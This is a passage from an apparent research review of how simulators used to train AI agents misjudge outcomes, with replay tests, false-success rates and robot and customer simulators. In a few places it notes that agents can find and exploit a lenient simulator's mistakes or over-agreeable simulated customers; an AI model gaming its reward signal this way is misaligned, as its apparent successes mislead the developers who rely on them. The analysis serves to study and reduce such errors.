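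This paper does score invalid calls separately. On a set of single calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, the rules caught every error of form. For errors of meaning, which the language model checks, GPT-4o caught 71%, GPT-4.1-nano 69% and Qwen-2.5-7B 63%. All three models accepted every correct call, so their only mistakes were accepting invalid ones.

The miss rates are not exactly false-acceptance rates, because the checking model also sees the user's request. Some of the errors may be calls that the real tool would accept but that don't do what the user wanted. The test also covers only the arguments, so it leaves out well-formed calls that the state makes invalid, such as the refund for order 48231.

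Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they looked at whole solutions, where simulated tools increased false failures but left the rate of false success unchanged. They took GPT-4o's answers to multi-step tasks, which the leaderboard's own program had marked as successful or failed, and had a language model judge each answer once with real tool results and once with simulated ones. The judge passed 12.5% of the failed solutions in both conditions, although these may not have been the same solutions. It wrongly failed 3.3% of the successful solutions with real tools and 8.7% with simulated tools.

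Some simulators predict separately whether an action will fail. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) uses one GPT-4 module to decide whether the current state meets an action's preconditions and another to work out how the action changes the state. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts a machine-learning program's terminal output before it runs, along with the type of error it will raise. On programs outside the model's training data, its more confident predictions matched the real run more often. Separate failure predictions can be scored on their own, which is harder when the only output is a page of text.

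### Websites and computer programs

A language model simulating a website has to infer the site's rules from its pages. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) recorded people carrying out 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with five working websites. They showed each model the current page and the correct next action, then asked it to choose between the real next page and a similar-looking page from the same recording. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

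The prediction matters because an agent may act on it. In a second test, GPT-4o picked the correct action from ten candidates 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% of the time when it also saw the real outcome of each action. A simulator that invents a good outcome for a bad action would presumably push the agent toward the wrong choice.

Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, repeated the two-way choice with steps from WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B scored 77%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored close to chance in the earlier test. The later test left out the first and last steps of each run and, according to the paper's formula, gave the model the agent's reasoning along with the action. Either difference, or the choice of tasks, could explain part of the gap, so single-step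 accuracy is hard to interpret without the details of the set-up.

Neither test scored invalid actions separately. Chae and colleagues used only correct human actions, so their sample probably contains none that the environment refused. Mei and colleagues drew on failed runs as well as successful ones, so their sample likely includes some refused actions, but they report a single accuracy for all actions. The format also makes leniency hard to detect, because the model only chooses between two existing pages, while a lenient simulator typically writes a new page on which the action has worked.

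Mei and colleagues also had the models write out the full procedure for a task. A language model then judged whether the steps were feasible and in the right order, using a reference procedure from the software's tutorials. Without the tutorials, 50–65% of the procedures agreed with the reference, compared with 85–95% when the models had them. This supports the idea that models do much better once they have the rules, but the improvement is partly due to the reference procedures coming from the same tutorials. All six scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 tasks. An impossible step counts against a procedure in the same way as a missing step, so the scores don't show how often a model assumed that an action would work when it wouldn't.

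When asked which of two short sequences of pages was more promising, the models chose the one from a successful run over the one from a failed run 84–87% of the time. A simulator that also assigns rewards needs this ability, but choosing the better of two runs is easier than noticing that a single run has failed.

*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring invented outcomes. It trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to list the items that change on a WebArena page after an action, and rewards it for agreement with the real changes. Reinforcement learning raised the share of predicted changes that really occurred from 49% to 73%. The remaining 27% include any invented confirmations, but also real changes described slightly wrongly, because only an exact match counts. The scores don't separate actions the site accepted from those it rejected.

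More recently, Long and colleagues tested a wider range of environments. They predict the next observation in terminals, code repositories, Android apps, websites and three EnvScaler environments, given the real transcript up to that point. Their main comparison gives one score per environment, averaged over successful and failed commands.

### Text games

The first systematic test of this kind was *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024), which collected 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games about everyday tasks and science, and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. The model received the full state of the game and an action, and had to return the new state. In some runs it also received the game's rules, which either a person or a language model had written from the code.

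GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the transitions in which something changed, and at most 54.1% without the rules. It was worst at changes that happen without direct action, such as a cup filling up after the agent has turned on the tap. When it predicted everything in one step, it often left such properties unchanged, much as newer models overlook side effects in EnvSimBench. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

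The researchers used only actions that each game listed as valid, but these can include actions with no effect, such as "eat dishwasher with dirty plate", an example in their prompts. Such actions are classed as transitions that change nothing, along with harmless commands such as looking around. When GPT-4 only had to list the direct effects of an action, it was right on 90.2% of this class with human-written rules and 84.6% without rules. Nearly all the errors must be changes that the game didn't make, so GPT-4 gave about 10% of these actions an effect they shouldn't have had, or about 15% without the rules. This is the study's closest measure to a false-acceptance rate, but the class also includes actions that the game carried out normally.

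Training can improve accuracy much more on steps where nothing changes than on steps where something does. Wu and colleagues trained their small model on the same games, with a reward for correct predictions. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, this raised accuracy from 39% to 84% where nothing changed, but only from 24% to 34% where something did. The model scored almost the same overall as GPT-4, 63% against 65%, although GPT-4 predicted 52% of the changes correctly.

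Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict the player's score, whether the game was over and whether the player had won. It was right 92.1% of the time with rules written by a language model, 81.8% with rules written by a person and 61.5% with no rules. These figures don't distinguish wins that GPT-4 announced too early from wins that it missed.

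## Replaying simulated successes in the real environment

In training, unlike in single-step tests, the simulator builds on its own earlier answers, and the reward often depends on how the whole run ends. In a replay test, researchers take the actions an agent used to work through a task in the simulator and run them in the real environment to see whether the task succeeds there too.

### How the test works

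*From Word to World*, a December 2025 preprint that has since appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, applies this test in four environments: ALFWorld, a game about household chores; SciWorld, a text-based laboratory; TextWorld, a set of adventure games; and WebShop, a mock shopping site. The "real" environment in each case is the original program.

The researchers recorded GPT-4o in 40,000 runs of each game and 70,000 runs of WebShop, keeping both failures and successes. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next response and whether the task had succeeded. The Qwen simulator exactly matched the real response on single steps 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, 98.6% in SciWorld, 79% in WebShop and 71% in TextWorld, where the same state can have many wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples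 and no fine-tuning, reached 77% in ALFWorld and 73% in SciWorld.

Seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, then attempted the tasks. Each agent has three success rates. The real rate comes from runs in which the agent works directly in the real environment. The simulated rate is the share of simulated runs that the simulator marks as successful. The replayed rate is the share of all simulated runs, including those marked as failures, whose actions complete the task when the researchers replay them in the real environment.

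The agent cannot react during a replay. If a door turns out to be locked in the real game, the next command runs anyway. A failed replay shows that this sequence of actions doesn't work, but the agent might have found the key if it had seen that the door was locked. A successful replay is only as reliable as the real environment's scoring. In one SciWorld example, the task is to measure the melting point of tin and then choose between two coloured boxes. The agent recalled that tin melts at about 232 °C and picked the right box without measuring anything, and the real game counted this as a success.

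### Successes that failed on replay

The clearest leniency appeared in TextWorld. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 100% of its runs inside the Qwen simulator, but 69.4% of them succeeded on replay. The simulator reported no failures, so the whole gap, 30.6% of runs, consists of false successes. The percentages are consistent with 173 runs, of which 53 failed on replay. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 100% in this simulator and 76.3% on replay.

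GPT-4o-mini solved 97.4% of these games when it worked in the real environment, and Gemini solved all of them, so the games were not too hard for either agent. The replays may have failed because the simulator accepted mistaken commands that the real game would have rejected, giving the agents no reason to correct them. The simulator could also have invented parts of the house. It received a description of the starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld, but in TextWorld it had to make up what lay behind each door, so a route that worked in the simulation may not exist in the real game. The paper doesn't report at which step the replays failed, which leaves both explanations open.

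Fine-tuning seems to matter a great deal. In *From Word to World*, the two fine-tuned simulators show almost no leniency in ALFWorld. Long and colleagues ran the same kind of replay in ALFWorld with a simulator that had only a prompt. It reported success in 97% of runs, but only 3% of runs succeeded on replay, so at least 94 of every 97 reported successes were false. When the agent worked in the real game, it succeeded in 93% of runs. Long and colleagues' own simulator, which consults rules and examples extracted from recorded runs, reported success in 88% of runs, and 85% of runs succeeded on replay.

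### Failures that succeeded on replay

In ALFWorld, the Qwen simulator was, if anything, slightly too strict. All seven agents succeeded at least as often on replay as in simulation, with average success rates of 59.2% on replay and 58.2% in simulation. The average was also higher on replay for new room layouts (50.6% against 48.7%) and new types of room (54.6% against 54.0%).

The largest case of false failure is in SciWorld, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.6% in the Qwen simulator but 58.0% on replay. In at least 12 of every 100 runs, then, its actions completed the task but the simulator did not register the success. Those runs make up more than a fifth of the runs that succeeded on replay, and an agent in training would have received no reward for them.

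The direction of the error depended on the simulator as well as the environment. The Llama simulator had the same training data as the other simulator, and their single-step accuracy in SciWorld was within a tenth of a point. Yet the Llama simulator overrated Claude, which scored 58.5% in simulation and 53.3% on replay, while the other simulator underrated it. Testing only single steps would not have revealed this difference.

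WebShop shows a kind of false failure that replay can't detect and that appears only when the simulated success rate is compared with the agent's real one. The agents' success rate averaged 30.2% in the real shop, 21.8% in the Qwen simulator and 20.1% on replay, so the simulator understated what the agents could do and replay didn't recover the missing successes. The recurring faults listed in the paper suggest why. In roughly 10% of cases the simulated page broke off just before the list of things the agent could click, and in roughly 5% a long run degenerated into repeated fragments of the instructions. An agent with nothing to click can't reach the right product, so its recorded actions also fail in the real shop.

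### What the difference between two rates hides

The simulated rate counts runs that succeed in both places plus false successes. The replayed rate counts runs that succeed in both places plus false failures. When one is subtracted from the other, the shared successes cancel:

simulated rate − replayed rate = false successes − false failures

The success rate in the simulator minus the success rate on replay equals false successes minus false failures (both as shares of all runs). A positive difference therefore gives a minimum for false successes, and a difference of zero gives almost no information. GPT-4.1 scored 12.2% in WebShop both in the Qwen simulator and on replay, which fits 11 successes in 90 runs each time. They may be the same 11 runs, or 11 false successes and 11 false failures. The share of simulated successes that are false could be anything from 0 to 100%, although a value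 near 0 is far more likely.

Averaging over agents hides more of the simulator's errors. In SciWorld, the average success rate was 42.1% in the Qwen simulator and 41.1% after replay, but the simulator overrated GPT-4-turbo by 13.4 points and underrated Claude by 12.3. Based on the averages alone, at least 2% of simulated successes were false. Calculating this minimum from each agent's results separately, with agents weighted equally, raises it to 9%.

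*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) avoids the problem by counting the two errors separately. Its simulators overrated weak agents in TextWorld, mostly through false successes, and made both kinds of error in WebShop. A new training method reduced false successes in WebShop from 7 to 5, 17 to 12 and 21 to 15 in three configurations of increasing model size. The paper treats replay as the decisive test because real and simulated WebShop runs differ too much in structure for their success rates to be directly comparable.

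The consistency ratio, the replayed rate divided by the real rate, is an even worse guide to leniency because it leaves out the simulated rate. The last column of this table gives the smallest false-success share compatible with the published rates.

| Environment and simulator | Agent | Real | Simulated | Replayed | Consistency ratio | Minimum false-success share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 97.4% | 100% | 69.4% | 0.71 | 31% |
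| SciWorld, Qwen | GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 50.0% | 36.6% | 0.99 | 27% |
| WebShop, Llama | GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 1.01 | 30% |
| WebShop, Qwen | GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0.58 | 0% |
| SciWorld, Qwen | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 0.88 | 0% |

The ratio compares how well an agent does when it plans in the simulator with how well it does when it works directly in the environment, so it doesn't measure how often simulated successes are false. GPT-4-turbo has nearly perfect ratios in two environments where more than a quarter of its simulated successes were false, and GPT-4.1 has a poor ratio although the published rates show no false successes. The comparison is also approximate. For example, GPT-5's simulated and replayed rates in ALFWorld fit 195 runs, but its real rate of 91.00% can't come from 195 runs, so the two rates in the ratio don't cover quite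 the same tasks.

The paper also gives the wrong average for the Llama simulator's replayed success rate in SciWorld. The printed figure is 30.52%, but the seven agents' rates average 40.5%, and only the higher figure agrees with the printed consistency ratio of 0.89. Both the preprint and the conference version contain the error, which makes the simulator appear to overstate success by 16 points instead of about 6.

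### Why weaker agents fared worse

With the Qwen simulator, GPT-4o-mini had a consistency ratio of 1.00 in ALFWorld, 0.70 in SciWorld, 0.71 in TextWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. The WebShop figure rests on very few runs, since the percentages are consistent with five simulated successes, of which at most one succeeded on replay. With the Llama simulator, none of GPT-4o-mini's WebShop runs succeeded on replay, so every simulated success was false. The paper reports that stronger agents such as GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude "reliably exceed 90%", but this holds only in ALFWorld and TextWorld. In WebShop, their ratios with the same simulator were between 0.58 and 0.82.

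The paper attributes this to drift from the training data, all of which came from GPT-4o. In one ALFWorld run, for example, the agent made an invalid move by typing "Take pillow 1" without naming the bed, and the simulator answered "Nothing happens", as the real game does. GPT-4o makes mistakes of this sort, so the training data contain the right reply to them. A weaker agent also makes other mistakes, and for those the simulator has to guess. This explanation is reasonable, but the paper doesn't report how many invalid moves each agent made or how many the simulator accepted.

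Like the careless refund agent, a weaker agent has more failures that a lenient simulator can turn into successes. Suppose the simulator does this to 10% of each agent's real failures. An agent that really succeeds 90% of the time will have 1 false success for every 90 true ones. An agent that really succeeds 10% of the time will have 9 false successes for every 10 true ones, so 47% of its simulated successes will be false. A simulator that is equally lenient towards both agents can therefore be far more misleading about the weaker one. This can't explain the TextWorld result, however, because GPT-4o-mini's real success rate there was very high.

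A fifth environment, StableToolBench, is an extreme case of training data that lacks mistakes. It consists of single calls to online tools, so there are no runs to replay. Before training the simulator, the researchers removed calls that had returned errors or incomplete information, leaving few or no examples of a tool refusing a request. Under the accompanying prompt, the model plays a server that must keep the error field empty and give a useful answer "even if the input parameters are incorrect". In about 7.5% of cases, the simulator invented detailed entries where the real tool returned something simpler. When asked for Japan's bank codes, it listed four banks with codes such as 12345678. That call was valid, so the answer isn't a lenient transition, but a payment agent that relied on those codes would fail outside the simulator.

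### What narrowed the gap

Starting WebShop runs from real search results raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio from 56% to nearly 100%. Otherwise, the simulator has to generate the results itself without access to the shop's listings, and if it makes up a product, the agent's next click has no counterpart in the real shop.

That is a large improvement, but probably not in leniency. Without the real results, GPT-4o scored 29.4% in the real shop, 17.4% in the simulator and 16.5% on replay. The simulator's main fault was derailing runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and there was little overstatement to correct. The paper gives the new ratio but not the new simulated rate, so readers can't check this. It reports the result only for GPT-4o, and the method needs access to the real search engine, which a developer may not have.

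They also widened the training data. For SciWorld, they trained one simulator on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs each by GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o-mini, which contributed to neither set, had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second. The average ratio for the four agents outside the training mix rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

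For those four agents, the average replayed rate barely moved, from 33.3% to 33.7%. The average ratio rose mainly because GPT-4o-mini's real rate is only 12.6%, so a four-point gain on replay raises its ratio a lot. Meanwhile, the average simulated rate jumped from 25.9% to 43.5%. The simulator trained on GPT-4o alone understated these agents' success by about 7 points, while the one trained on several agents overstated it by about 10, which means at least 22% of its simulated successes were false. The added agents include two that succeed far more often than GPT-4o, which may have made the simulator more likely to predict success. The broader data improved the simulator by the paper's measure but also made it more lenient.

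### Checking a purchase before committing

The paper tests two practical uses of a simulator in which a false success could do harm. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so a wrong one can't be undone. The agent therefore simulated each purchase first and bought the item only if the simulator predicted success. Otherwise it continued shopping, up to a fixed number of checks.

In a preprint by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), all seven agents succeeded more often with up to two checks than with none. The gains ranged from 1 point for Claude, which already succeeded 61% of the time, to 15.6 points for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o kept improving with more checks, from 29.4% with none to 34.9% with up to ten. GPT-4-turbo fell from 33.3% with up to two checks to 29.4% with up to ten and 25.6% with up to fifty. The researchers recommend between two and ten checks because they think repeated checking changes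 the conversation and pushes the agent into unfamiliar behaviour.

Leniency is another possible reason for the decline, but the experiment didn't test it. If the simulator approves a wrong purchase 10% of the time, an agent that proposes ten wrong purchases has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the errors are independent. The agent is then searching for the simulator's mistakes, even without training.

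A lenient simulator does limited harm in this role. When it wrongly approves a purchase, the agent buys what it would have bought without the check. A false failure can be worse, because it blocks a correct purchase and sends the agent to look for another product. Rising success rates suggest that false failures were not common enough to outweigh the benefit of the check, but the paper gives no rate for either error.

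### Fine-tuning on simulated runs

For the second use, the researchers collected 1,000 successful runs each for SciWorld and WebShop from the simulator, and the same numbers from the real environments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the real runs, the simulated runs, or mixtures of the two. In SciWorld the simulated runs worked as well as the real ones, and using all 2,000 worked better than either set alone. In WebShop the simulated runs were also competitive, and mixtures gave the steadiest results. The simulator had learned from GPT-4o's behaviour, but a different model acted as the agent in these runs, so the simulator wasn't simply repeating its training data.

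The simulator's own prediction determined which simulated runs counted as successful, according to the paper's appendix, which describes no check in the real environment. Some of the 1,000 runs in each set were therefore probably false successes. In the replay tests with the Qwen simulator, at least 9% of simulated successes in SciWorld and at least 8% in WebShop were false, averaged equally across the seven agents. If the agent that collected the runs was typical, each set contained roughly 80 or more runs that would fail in the real environment.

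The good results suggest that this much contamination did little harm to supervised fine-tuning in these two environments. A false success can still consist mostly of sensible steps, which the agent also learns to copy. But the researchers didn't fine-tune an agent only on simulated runs that had succeeded when replayed, so how much the false successes hurt is unknown. They could have done this, because SciWorld and WebShop are ordinary programs that they had already used for replays. False failures were less of a concern because the researchers discarded every run that the simulator judged unsuccessful, which loses some good runs but doesn't teach the agent anything wrong.

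## Why simulators predict success: evidence from data, model judgement and robots

The replay tests found both lenient and harsh simulators, sometimes with the same training data, so leniency can't be a fixed trait of language models. Four causes could produce it. The simulator's training data may contain few failures. The underlying model may be biased towards good outcomes, or towards agreeing with whatever it is told. The simulator may lack the rules or facts that make an action invalid. And over a long run, it may lose track of what has already happened.

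### Records with few failures

Developers often remove failures from training data on purpose. *LAM SIMULATOR* (2025), a framework that produces training data for tool-using agents, keeps a run only if the agent made no errors or corrected each one with its next action. This makes sense for an agent that learns by copying, but a simulator trained on the same runs would have few examples of tools rejecting calls.

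Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied the consequences in ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot. Its simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and the commands sent to its joints. The developers released 10,000 rows of data, covering 200 seconds of walking in which the robot never falls. Singh rebuilt the network, trained it on these data and then trained walking policies inside it.

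In three of the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics program, they fell in all 80 episodes. The policies' simulated returns were between 3.8 and 5.1. A policy trained in the developers' own released simulator had a simulated return of 2.1, but it fell in only 10% of its physics episodes. Given the true movements leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

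Missing falls probably explain only part of this. The failed policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did, so the simulators were also predicting movements unlike any in that data. The released simulator missed all eight of the falls Singh tested it on, yet it still produced policies that could walk. The test is also limited because Singh built the physics program by hand and ran nothing on a real robot.

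Singh then generated 6 million transitions that included clumsy and random movement, and the error reversed, from almost no imagined falls to far too many. The developers' policy fell in 1 of 80 physics episodes, but in 15.5% of imagined episodes in a simulator trained on the new data, and in 26.6% after training for twice as long. Singh traces part of the result to mistakes in scaling the data and to short training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding failures.

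### Why a simulator can ignore the action

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains how records of success could produce this error. Such records usually show one action from each situation, so a simulator can fit them by learning what normally happens next, without learning how the result depends on the action. For example, if every recorded refund call has a valid order number, a simulator can predict "confirmed" without using the number.

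The researchers tested this on models that predict the result of a robot arm's movements. Starting from successful demonstrations, they altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, then ran the altered actions to see which failed. The model gives each sequence of actions a value for task success, and the researchers counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They compared a model fine-tuned only on the official data with one also trained on the altered runs, both failed and successful. The altered runs came only from LIBERO-Goal, one of four groups of simulated tasks.

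| Task group | Training data | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Official only | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.495 |
| LIBERO-Goal | With altered runs | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Official only | 64.0% | 36.3% | 0.522 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | With altered runs | 47.7% | 35.0% | 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | Official only | 53.9% | 57.4% | 0.466 |
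| LIBERO-Object | With altered runs | 37.4% | 59.4% | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | Official only | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.483 |
| LIBERO-10 | With altered runs | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.493 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the repair, the model rated 80% of the failures and 69% of the successes in LIBERO-Goal as successful. Xu and colleagues call this inability to tell them apart failure insensitivity, and distinguish it from optimism. In LIBERO-10 the same model rated almost everything as a failure, possibly because its values shrink with the number of steps left and these tasks are long. Measuring only optimism would have given an excellent score of 2.5% and missed that the model wrongly failed nearly every successful run.

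The repair worked on LIBERO-Goal, but false failures rose from 31% to 38%. Its effect varied between training runs, with four separately repaired models rating between 30% and 43% of the failures as successes. The kind of failure also mattered. With the same number of failures for each task, altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for the policy's own failed runs. An altered demonstration gives the simulator two actions with different results from the same starting point, so it has to use the action to predict the result.

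On a physical robot arm, a video model fine-tuned only on successes predicted an outcome closer to success for 27 of 30 failing sequences. Two repaired models did so for 10 and 12 of 30. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) also reports a simulator that wrongly predicted success under noisy actions, but did so less after training on noisy runs. When the researchers added 8,000 failed runs to its training data, the average real success rate of policies trained inside it rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, which is well within the variation between runs.

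### Fine-tuning on successes

In *MIRABENCH*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of video models for the same error. They altered a robot's actions in six ways that should make the task fail, such as letting an object slip while the robot carries it, and checked whether the predicted video still showed success. The videos preserved the failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases, depending on the configuration. Wan 2.1 scored highest, possibly in part because its videos were poor. In a pilot study, only 6.9% of its videos looked physically plausible, and a garbled video rarely shows a recognisable success.

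The most useful comparison is of DreamDojo-2B before and after fine-tuning on mostly successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot. The fine-tuned version completed 92% of normal tasks, up from 14%, but preserved failures in only 23.1% of cases, down from 48.7%. These percentages are consistent with 39 test cases, which would mean a drop from 19 cases to 9. The larger 14B version preserved failures in 12.8% of cases both before and after fine-tuning, so its bias toward success must have come from somewhere else.

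Some of these predicted successes may have been right. Yang and colleagues count the altered actions as failures because they were altered. When Xu and colleagues altered actions with the same six methods, including mild versions, and ran them in LIBERO-Goal, 1,196 of 1,680 sequences still succeeded.

Some video models do predict failures. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a robot video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still produced realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target. It may have learned these in earlier training. *WMPO* (2025) reports that its model predicted most failed attempts to fit a square onto a stick. In the one missed failure it shows, the video was accurate until the last frame, when the square should have got stuck. Neither paper gives a false-success rate.

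### The right score for the wrong reasons

A simulator can predict about the right number of failures but be wrong about the stages at which they happen. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran five robot policies in seven video simulators and in a conventional physics environment, RoboTwin. The best simulator's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with RoboTwin's, but its correlation for the stages at which policies failed was only 0.052. Two sets of RoboTwin runs had correlations of 0.942 and 0.903 with each other on the same measures, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

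In one task, where the robot arranges blocks by size, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference episodes and while placing a block in 16%. In one simulator, these figures were 6% and 46%, so an agent trained there would practise placing blocks when it most needed to practise grasping them. In the refund shop, a simulator might reject order 48231 because "the customer is not logged in". The call should fail, but the agent learns from this error to ask for a password instead of looking up the order.

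Another test used 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes, chosen because a policy's success rate had dropped by at least 30 percentage points between the two. The simulators understated the drop in 400 of 420 comparisons. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of 20 points. Understating the drop isn't always a sign of leniency, because a simulator can also do so by showing too many failures in the easier scene.

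The evidence from robots probably carries over best to small simulators fine-tuned on recorded runs. Robot models predict pixels or joint positions, where a slightly loose grip can be almost invisible until the object falls. Tools usually report a rejected request in words, and a large language model has been trained on many error messages before it is fine-tuned as a simulator. It may therefore predict that a refund fails even if every refund in its recorded runs succeeded.

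For language-model simulators, the closest evidence is the SciWorld simulator in *From Word to World*, which became more lenient when it was trained on runs from several agents instead of one. A higher share of successful runs could explain the change, but so could the mix of agents. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) keeps failed runs in the training data for its simulators of a text-based laboratory and WebArena's websites, because they show how a poor action leads to a bad result. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that the failed runs help.

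### A lean towards good outcomes

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 language models about 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether someone will pass an exam. Each model estimated the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The score is the first estimate minus the probability of success implied by the second, so a model that answers 60% to both questions scores 60 − (100 − 60) = +20. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, which the paper calls optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7, which it calls pessimistic.

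This is weaker evidence of optimism than it appears. The score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it stays the same if success and failure trade places. A model that answers 90% for success and 10% for failure gets zero, however bad the real odds are. A positive score shows that a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names, which is closer to agreement than to optimism. This tendency could still matter for a simulator, because an agent that sends "refund order 48231" has named the outcome it wants.

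The bias appeared only when the models had to fill in the probability themselves. When a scenario stated the probability, all the models repeated it. Cho and Koshiyama also compared raw models with versions their developers had trained further to act as assistants. This training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs.

Forecasting also differs from simulation, and the results for models in both this test and EnvSimBench do not suggest that the bias carries over. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 score about +10 on this test, yet both reproduced most of EnvSimBench's error messages exactly. Sonnet 4.6, the most pessimistic model on this test, was the one that confirmed the rejected workout.

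### Simulated people who agree too readily

Language models also play the customers in many training environments. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. It used 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, the simulator received the real exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

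The simulated messages were 0.40 points too keen for customers who didn't buy, but only 0.09 points too keen for those who did. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of their messages, compared with 25.1% for real ones, and were considering the offer in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. Customers who in reality said they were busy and stopped replying stayed interested in the simulation, although the simulator invented almost no purchases. An agent that trains against these simulated customers can learn to exploit them.

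Even a perfect simulator would produce some difference between the two groups. A customer who is about to leave tends to reply coldly, and nobody can predict every cold reply from the earlier conversation. A simulator with exactly the right mix of replies would therefore make eventual non-buyers slightly too warm and eventual buyers slightly too cold. The simulated customers were too warm in both groups, which points to a general bias towards warmth.

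Chen then told the simulator that customers could be uninterested or impatient. The average bias fell to about a fifth of its earlier size, but the difference between the groups barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations. Chen concludes that better prompts can't solve the problem. Another reading is that the instruction removed most of the bias, and what remained came from the simulator not knowing what the customer was thinking. A prompt can't supply that information unless the developer has it.

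Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSimulator*, found a similar bias when language models predicted what people do on a short-video platform. The models predicted too many likes, clicks and purchases. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 9,881 examples of real behaviour, each with a written explanation of the user's likely state of mind, raised its average score from 30.8 to 41.4 on a 100-point scale and led it to predict fewer positive actions. Fine-tuning on the same examples without the explanations raised the score only to 31.6, so data on real behaviour was not enough by itself.

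Findings about simulated people apply only loosely to simulated software, because a person can be persuaded, while a tool rejects a request when a rule or record requires it. A simulator that plays both the customer and the tools can still make both kinds of error.

### Rules and facts that the simulator can't see

Without the shop's records, a simulator can't tell a real order number from a wrong one. If 95% of the recorded calls are valid, it will be right most often by accepting every number. When facts are hidden and failures are rare, a simulator can therefore become lenient simply by maximising its accuracy. A prompt that stresses error checking may instead push it towards rejecting numbers.

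*SynthTools* provides direct evidence that gaps in the rules cause errors, although most of the errors are false failures. Its language model simulates tools from written descriptions. The developers stress-tested each tool with 8 to 10 calls, and 94% of the responses were correct. In one type of test, many of the errors arose because the description didn't cover a particular case, so the simulator had to invent the tool's behaviour. Of all the errors, 58.3% were wrong rejections of valid calls (roughly 3.5% of all responses) and 10% were missed violations (roughly 0.6%).

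Those figures don't give a false-acceptance rate, which would require the number of calls that should have failed. The tools are also synthetic, so "correct" means consistent with the written description. A real shop may have an unwritten rule, or a database the description leaves out, and this test can't count the violations a simulator misses as a result.

Wang and colleagues' text games come closer to isolating the effect of rules on leniency, because GPT-4 invented effects for fewer actions with human-written rules than with none. Access to the rules doesn't prevent every error, since the models in EnvSimBench had the tools' code and still rejected some valid calls.

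### Losing track of earlier steps

A simulator that loses track of earlier events can be too lenient or too strict. It will accept a second refund if it loses track of the first, and reject a valid request if it loses track of the customer's login. Single-step tests can't detect either mistake.

Most of the available evidence comes from observing simulators in use. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes simulators that invented details and contradicted their earlier state while agents trained inside them. The agents' behaviour collapsed on some kinds of task. The simulators' faults were worse in ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, than in diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage over several steps. The researchers later changed the prompts to address these faults. These observations show that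 inconsistent state can do damage, but they don't distinguish forgetting from invention or show how often lenient errors occur.

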